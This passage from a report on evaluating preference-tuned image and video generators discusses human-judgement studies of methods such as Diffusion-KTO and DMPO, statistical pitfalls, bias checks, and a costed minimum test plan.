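| Real clips against human-labelled pairs, Wan2.1 | 70% | 312 judgements | 64–75% | Yes |

The first two rows assume that Li and colleagues split their 300 responses evenly among three comparisons. Diffusion-KTO's lead over Diffusion-DPO is distinguishable from a tie, but the Diffusion-DPO model was a released checkpoint that did worse than fine-tuning in the automatic comparison above. The lead over fine-tuning is better evidence that Diffusion-KTO itself improves the results.

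Diffusion-DRO reports the share of prompts each model won by majority vote, which can make a small preference look large. If each of the 35 voters per prompt had a 55% chance of choosing one model, that model would win about 72% of prompts. Real preferences vary between prompts, so the effect is usually smaller, but developers should also report the share of individual votes.

Extra votes on the same pair also add less information than votes on new pairs. If $m$ people judge each of $k$ pairs and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the judgements are worth about

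$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The 65.3% agreement among ImageReward's annotators corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Three judgements on each of 100 pairs are then worth about 186 independent judgements. Single judgements on 300 different prompts would be worth 300, and generating the additional images costs little.

### A human comparison with fine-tuning included

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization* uses human judges to compare its new method, DMPO, with all the main baselines. DMPO trains on the same human-labelled pairs as Diffusion-DPO. Its loss is meant to concentrate on the outputs people like most instead of covering everything they like.

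The developers used 100 prompts from three test sets and generated one image per prompt with each model. They paired DMPO's images with those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning, Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and DSPO, which gave 500 pairs. Annotators made 1,500 judgements without knowing which model had produced each image. For each pair, they said which image they preferred, which looked better and which matched the prompt better. DMPO outperformed every other model on all three questions.

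The comparison with fine-tuning is the most informative. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO's win rate was 67.2% by PickScore, but between 50.2% and 53.2% by the other four scores. People preferred DMPO, which suggests that it learned something from the pairs that fine-tuning on the winners missed, and that four of the five scores barely reflected this difference.

The total implies three judgements per pair, although the paper gives "2 to 3" annotators. With three, the result against each opponent would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The developers chose the best checkpoint of their own model but used the released checkpoints for Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO, so the training was not fully matched.

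The study also compares each of the other methods only with DMPO, not with one another. It therefore can't show whether likes and dislikes (Diffusion-KTO) work as well as pairs (Diffusion-DPO), or whether either method works better than fine-tuning on good examples alone.

### What a single preference question misses

An overall preference combines several qualities, and one can improve while another gets worse. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, by Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, studies beauty, freedom from artifacts, anatomy, composition and the presence of requested objects separately. A developer who cares about one of these should ask raters about it directly.

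**Prompt fidelity.** Automatic checklists can cover many details. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses a checklist in which some questions depend on others, so a question about the colour of a hat applies only if there is a hat. The study turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 questions this way, and a vision-language model answered them. But a checklist that covers only requested content can reward images with unwanted additions. When a prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a model trained this way also added a solid wooden horse. People should therefore check for unwanted additions and for errors in the questions.

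**Realism and style.** The same developers examined 205 prompts on which their best early model did worse than the original. The model had added unrequested, garbled text and shifted towards photographs even when the prompt named an illustrator's style. Judges should rate realism when the prompt asks for a photograph, and otherwise rate how faithfully the image follows the requested style.

To assess variety, the developer can measure the distance between several images for the same prompt, as Zhang and Liu did, and ask people to compare small sets of images.

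A tuned model can have a good average win rate and still serve one group of users badly. If 80% of users prefer the tuned model 65% of the time and the other 20% prefer it only 30% of the time, the overall win rate is still 58%. The developer should recruit judges from the groups who will use the generator and report each group's results separately.

How a model depicts people needs a separate check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned model inherits stereotypes from the original, and that Pick-a-Pic's preferences may favour inappropriate images. The developer can run neutral prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a portrait", before and after tuning and compare the ages, skin tones and genders that appear. Vision-language models can do some of this checking. *MJ-Bench* found them more accurate than small scorers on safety and bias, although the small scorers did better than open vision-language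 models on prompt match and image quality.

### A minimum test plan

A developer can run a basic version of these tests in six steps:

1. Before training, set aside 400 varied prompts for the final test and a separate set for choosing settings and checkpoints.
2. Train a supervised fine-tuning baseline from the same checkpoint, on the same images and with a similar budget.
3. Generate images for every test prompt with the original, fine-tuned and newly tuned models. Use the same sampler settings, and don't pick the best image from several attempts.
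4. Show each pair in random order to someone who doesn't know which model made which image. Allow ties, and report wins, ties and losses.
5. Collect the judgements below, using a new prompt for each judgement within a comparison.
6. Report automatic scores too, marking any scorer that helped to choose the data, the settings or the checkpoint.

| Question | What people see | Judgements | Largest margin |
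|---|---|---|---|
| Is the new model better than the original? | One image from each | 400 | 5 points |
| Is it better than fine-tuning? | One image from each | 400 | 5 points |
| Does it follow prompts better than fine-tuning? | One image from each, with the prompt | 200 | 7 points |
| Is it more realistic, or closer to the requested style, than fine-tuning? | One image from each | 100 | 10 points |
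| Is it as varied as the original? | Four images from each | 100 | 10 points |
| Does it depict people differently from the original? | Single images, 100 from each model | 200 | 14 points for the difference |

The total is 1,400 human judgements. If the developer recruits 100 judges from each of four user groups for the first question, and each judge gives one judgement, every group's result will have a margin of error of 10 points at no extra cost.

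With 400 judgements and no ties, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%. With 100 judgements, it has the same chance of detecting a rate of about 64%. A developer who expects a smaller improvement, such as a 55% win rate, would need nearly 800 judgements.

At 18 seconds each, the 1,400 judgements would take seven hours, plus some extra time for comparing sets of four images. Seven hours would cost $84 at $10 an hour with a 20% platform fee, or about $600 at the $85 an hour that Hu and colleagues paid professional annotators. For video, at 20 seconds per clip, the 1,100 comparisons between two single clips alone would take about 12 hours.

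The developer can use the same human judgements to check an AI judge. If the AI judge favours the new model more often than people do on these 400 prompts, it will probably have the same bias on thousands of further prompts. But once the developer uses the human judgements to adjust the generator, they become training data, and testing the next version requires new human judgements.
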